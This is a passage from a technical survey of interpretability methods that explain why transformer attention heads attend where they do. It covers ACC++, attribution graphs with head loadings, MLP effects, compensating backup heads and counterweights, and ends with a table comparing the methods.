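Each candidate adds something to the score of every key, and together the candidates give the exact scores. ACC had ranked them with a linear stand-in for attention, whereas ACC++ uses the real softmax. It multiplies all the scores by a number t that rises from 0 to 1, so the attention pattern changes gradually from uniform to the real one. If c_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of key j, w_j(t) is that key's attention weight at step t, and s is the token of interest, the candidate's credit is

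credit_i = ∫₀¹ w_s(t) × (c_is − Σ_j w_j(t) c_ij) dt

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token's score with what it adds to all tokens' scores on average. Suppose there are two keys, and candidate X adds 4 to both scores while candidate Y adds 3 to the first only. Ranking candidates by their contribution to the first score would put X at the top, but X gets zero credit because it raises both scores equally. Y gets a credit of 0.45, the whole rise in the first token's weight from 0.50 to 0.95.

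ACC++ then removes the candidates one by one, starting with the highest credit, and recomputes the attention weight each time. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become the explanation. In the IOI experiments, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of visible tokens, or about 0.16 with 16 tokens. This procedure is fast, but it may not find the smallest set. It also shows only that the weight would fall below the threshold without these signals, not that the signals alone would produce the attention.

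To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logits, explains the attention of each head among them, and repeats the process for the earlier heads it finds.

### One matrix for every distance

Rotary encodings are awkward for this approach because they give a head a different QK matrix at each distance, and so a different set of singular directions. ACC++ moves the rotation into the residual stream vectors instead. For a query at position i, with rotation R_i, it replaces x_q by

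x̃_q = W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q x_q

The pseudoinverse W_Q⁺ maps a query back to a residual stream vector that would produce it. Since W_Q W_Q⁺ is the identity, multiplying x̃_q by W_Q gives the rotated query R_i W_Q x_q. The same step on the key side leaves one fixed QK matrix per head. ACC++ handles biases similarly, by adding a vector to the residual stream that W_Q or W_K maps to the bias.

The formula is exact if W_Q and W_K have full rank, and Franco and colleagues confirmed that the matrices in their models also allowed accurate calculation. But the rotation can still give the same feature different components along a singular direction at different positions, so a direction doesn't necessarily have one meaning throughout a text.

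### Smaller circuits, partly readable

The circuits from ACC++ are much smaller than those from ACC. These are averages for IOI and for a task that involves choosing the right gendered pronoun:

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
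| Pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

The smaller circuits matched circuits found by other methods about as well as the larger ones did, so the extra nodes were probably noise. Most signals used only one singular direction. Removing signals changed performance on IOI more than removing random ones did, even though it barely changed the residual stream vectors. The exact sizes depend on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues chose from the distribution of attention weights in each model.

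To label the signals, they searched 10,000 texts for the token pairs with the strongest match and had a language model describe what the top 40 had in common. They then tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell 20 of these examples from 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge did significantly better than chance, which was the case for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

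This is an easy test, because the describing model had already seen the 20 top examples and the alternatives were random. The judge's median accuracy was still only 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, and guessing would give 50%. SAE features reached 76% in an earlier study. Franco and colleagues present the test as a way to separate signal from noise, not as a measure of how good the descriptions are.

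The circuits nevertheless show that L9H9 copies the right name in different prompts but attends to it for different reasons, which a description of that head alone would miss. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 attends to it because of this mark. When the right name comes first, as in "Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave a snack to", the mark would pick out the wrong person, and L9H9 relies instead on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

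The differences that matter also vary between models. GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while Pythia's depended more on the wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". In mGPT, a multilingual model, the same heads were involved across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals they received were specific to one language.

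ACC++ needs only one forward pass for each prompt, with no altered prompts and no additional networks to train. This takes little computation, but it still requires running the whole model, because the trace begins at the logits. Labelling the signals requires many more runs.

### Why attribution graphs froze attention

An attribution graph traces a model's computation from feature to feature instead of from head to head. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers built such graphs with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce what an MLP does using a few active features at a time. The features are the nodes of the graph, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another.

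*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains the procedure for a single text. The procedure replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the new model matches the original exactly on this text. It then treats the attention patterns and the layer normalisation divisors as constants. With the patterns fixed, a head only multiplies vectors by fixed numbers and adds them up. The effects of different features can therefore be added, and one backward pass gives all the edges into one node of the graph. Repeating this for every node gives the whole graph.

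Treating attention weights as constants leaves any effect a feature has on the attention pattern out of the graph. Suppose a value vector would add 10 to a logit at full attention, and a feature at the query position raises its attention weight from 0.1 to 0.8. The feature then raises the contribution from 1 to 8, but the graph omits this effect because the weight is fixed at 0.8. Except when a position attends to itself, the query position can affect a head's output only through the attention pattern, so the graph omits almost all query-side effects.

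The graphs also added up the effects of all the heads between two features, so they did not show which heads were responsible. The answer to the question about the colour of a banana depended on that information. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts the missing query-key information made the original graphs useless.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, has the same limitation. It stores the attention weights as constants, so its graphs show where information flows but not why the model attends there.

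### Head loadings

Kamath and colleagues restored part of the missing information by splitting each edge into head loadings, the amounts that individual heads contribute. If feature s at one position affects feature t at a later position, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t × (f_t^T W_OV^h f_s) × attention weight of h from t to s

Here a is each feature's activation and f is its vector. The expression in brackets measures how strongly the head turns the first feature into the second. Once the loadings show which heads produced an edge, the QK attributions of those heads show which feature pairs raised their attention scores.

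This calculation works only if each edge passes through a single attention layer. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and information can travel between them through many combinations of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers give 13^5 = 371,293 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAE features of the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then has three parts, which come from the attention layer, the MLP and the residual stream.

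The trade-off is that the new graphs lose some of the simplicity of the old ones. A transcoder makes the step through an MLP linear, whereas the new graphs use gradients through the original MLP, which may be accurate only near the particular text. The SAEs are also used only to find features, and can't be run by themselves as a replacement for part of the model. The alternatives would have kept the MLP steps linear, but with the larger errors mentioned earlier.

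Loadings and QK attributions also measure different things, so multiplying them doesn't give a feature's effect on the answer. A loading is the amount of information a head moves at its current attention weight, while a QK attribution is a share of the score before the softmax. If a head already gives a token 99% of its attention, a feature that adds a little to the score changes almost nothing, however large the loading is. ACC++ deals with the softmax more directly, but its signals are harder to interpret than SAE features.

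### What the heads write and the MLPs compute

Even a complete account of why every head attends where it does would leave out what the heads write. Merullo and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing an inhibition head's output with a vector along its communication channel. Depending on the vector's sign and size, the name mover avoided either the first or the second name. The replacement did not depend on where the inhibition head attended, so no one could have predicted the result from that head's attention pattern.

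MLPs supply many of the inputs that queries and keys depend on. When Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the ACC++ circuit includes a signal from an MLP that makes a head attend from "is" to "Dallas". The signal's label is about geographic associations. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce this signal, so it only partly explains why the head attends to "Dallas".

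Sometimes the decisive step is in an MLP. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a factual statement is true. They used pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and replaced the activations of one or two MLP neurons with those from the opposite statement. This removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron was enough. Query-key analysis might explain how information about the statement reached the neuron's position, but not how the neuron turned it into a judgement.

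*Beyond Components* includes MLPs by taking the SVD of every matrix in a layer, along with the QK and OV matrices, and training a mask on their singular directions. The training removes as many directions as it can while keeping the model's predictions on a task nearly the same, which shows which directions the task needs. Unlike ACC++, it requires training for each task and pairs of normal and altered prompts, and it doesn't trace which earlier component caused a particular head to attend.

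### Heads that compensate

An explanation can also be right about how the model normally runs but wrongly predict what happens when part of the model is changed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on another text, then compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. Many late heads showed some compensation, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose.

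Part of the effect, possibly 30%, comes from layer normalisation rather than from other heads or MLPs. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the final residual stream vector, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the logit is 10 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit gains about 0.2, which would offset a large part of the 0.5 loss.

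Another part of the compensation follows from query-key matching. When the name movers are removed, the query of L10H7, GPT-2's copy-suppression head, contains a weaker prediction, so the head suppresses the predicted name less. Rushing and Nanda note that earlier work had partly explained the compensation in IOI this way. Someone who understood L10H7's query could have expected this effect, but studying the name movers alone would not reveal it.

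When a head is removed, other heads can compensate and hide almost all of its importance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed GPT-2's three main name movers together. The right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

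Gong and colleagues proved that a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone may all fail to distinguish a backup head that does nothing in normal operation from an irrelevant head. They instead measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once without the main heads, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The method requires a few model runs for each head, and the analyst has to choose the main heads first.

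### Counterweights instead of backups

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that components switch on to repair damage. In their true-or-false task, they varied the strength λ of the signal from the main neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 the difference between true and false is gone, and at −1 the neurons carry the signal for the opposite statement. They found that a later component's contribution to the right verdict follows roughly a straight line:

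contribution = own + γλ

The first term, own, is what the component contributes independently of the main neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is gone. Its contribution rises only because it no longer opposes the signal, although it may look as if the component is compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight.

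Of the 81 later directions they tested across the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, and all seven were counterweights. The line also predicted contributions at strengths they didn't use to fit it, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, but it stopped fitting beyond λ = −1. They selected the directions for their clear links to words about truth, so these proportions may not hold for components in general.

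This account is compatible with backups that look dormant. If own is 3 and γ is −3, the component contributes 3 when the signal is gone. In the normal model, its measured contribution is zero, even though it is responding to the signal.

If the response is always there, it should be detectable in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well a main neuron's write direction aligns with the weights through which a later component reads. Across the 81 directions, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.73. But the measure doesn't show whether a component supports or opposes the signal. It also leaves out changes in attention patterns, which one would need to predict in cases where a head compensates by attending to a different token.

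### Errors in the replacement

Methods that use transcoders or SAEs also have to deal with reconstruction error, and small errors in each layer don't guarantee that the whole model stays faithful to the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces one MLP's output from how well the whole model works after the replacement. Transcoders reproduced the output moderately well, but the model's predictions moved much further from the original than they did with methods that kept a small number of the MLP's own neurons.

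The error terms in an attribution graph can obscure this problem. They make the graph's output match the model's exactly on the text under study, however poor the transcoders are, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The error terms would be different on another text. ACC++ avoids reconstruction error because its candidates add up exactly to the attention scores. But in Gemma-2 2B, 69% of its signals failed the test for interpretability, so much of the circuit is still not understood.

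### Comparing the methods

The methods described so far need different amounts of information about the model, and each leaves out something that another one covers:

| Method | Needs | Explains | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tables | Weights | Which tokens match in the first layer | Information written by earlier layers |
| Composed matrices | Weights, and the earlier head's pattern | How one head's output changes another's attention | MLPs between the heads |
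| Positional kernels | Weights and sample text | Attention by distance, and average content | Precise retrieval of one token |
| Contrastive covariance | Queries and keys from thousands of prompts | The subspace for a chosen feature | Features nobody thought to test |
| QK attributions | A forward pass and trained SAEs | Feature pairs behind one score | Competition between keys, and SAE error |
| Rules about features | Trained SAEs, usually with example texts | When an output feature is active | Scores that combine many pairs |
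| Compact proofs | Weights | A guaranteed minimum accuracy | So far, anything beyond very small models |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights and training on text | Matches that several heads share | Behaviours with many dimensions, as single units |
| Graphs with frozen attention | A forward pass and trained transcoders | Which features affect which others | Why heads attend, and which heads matter |
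| Graphs with head loadings | A forward pass and SAEs at every layer | Which heads moved information, and the feature pairs behind their scores | Linear steps through MLPs, and automatic detection of inhibition |
| ACC++ | One forward pass, and more to label signals | Which earlier outputs caused the attention | How MLPs produced their signals |
| Removing heads together | Several runs for each head | Which heads compensate for others | Why those heads attend |
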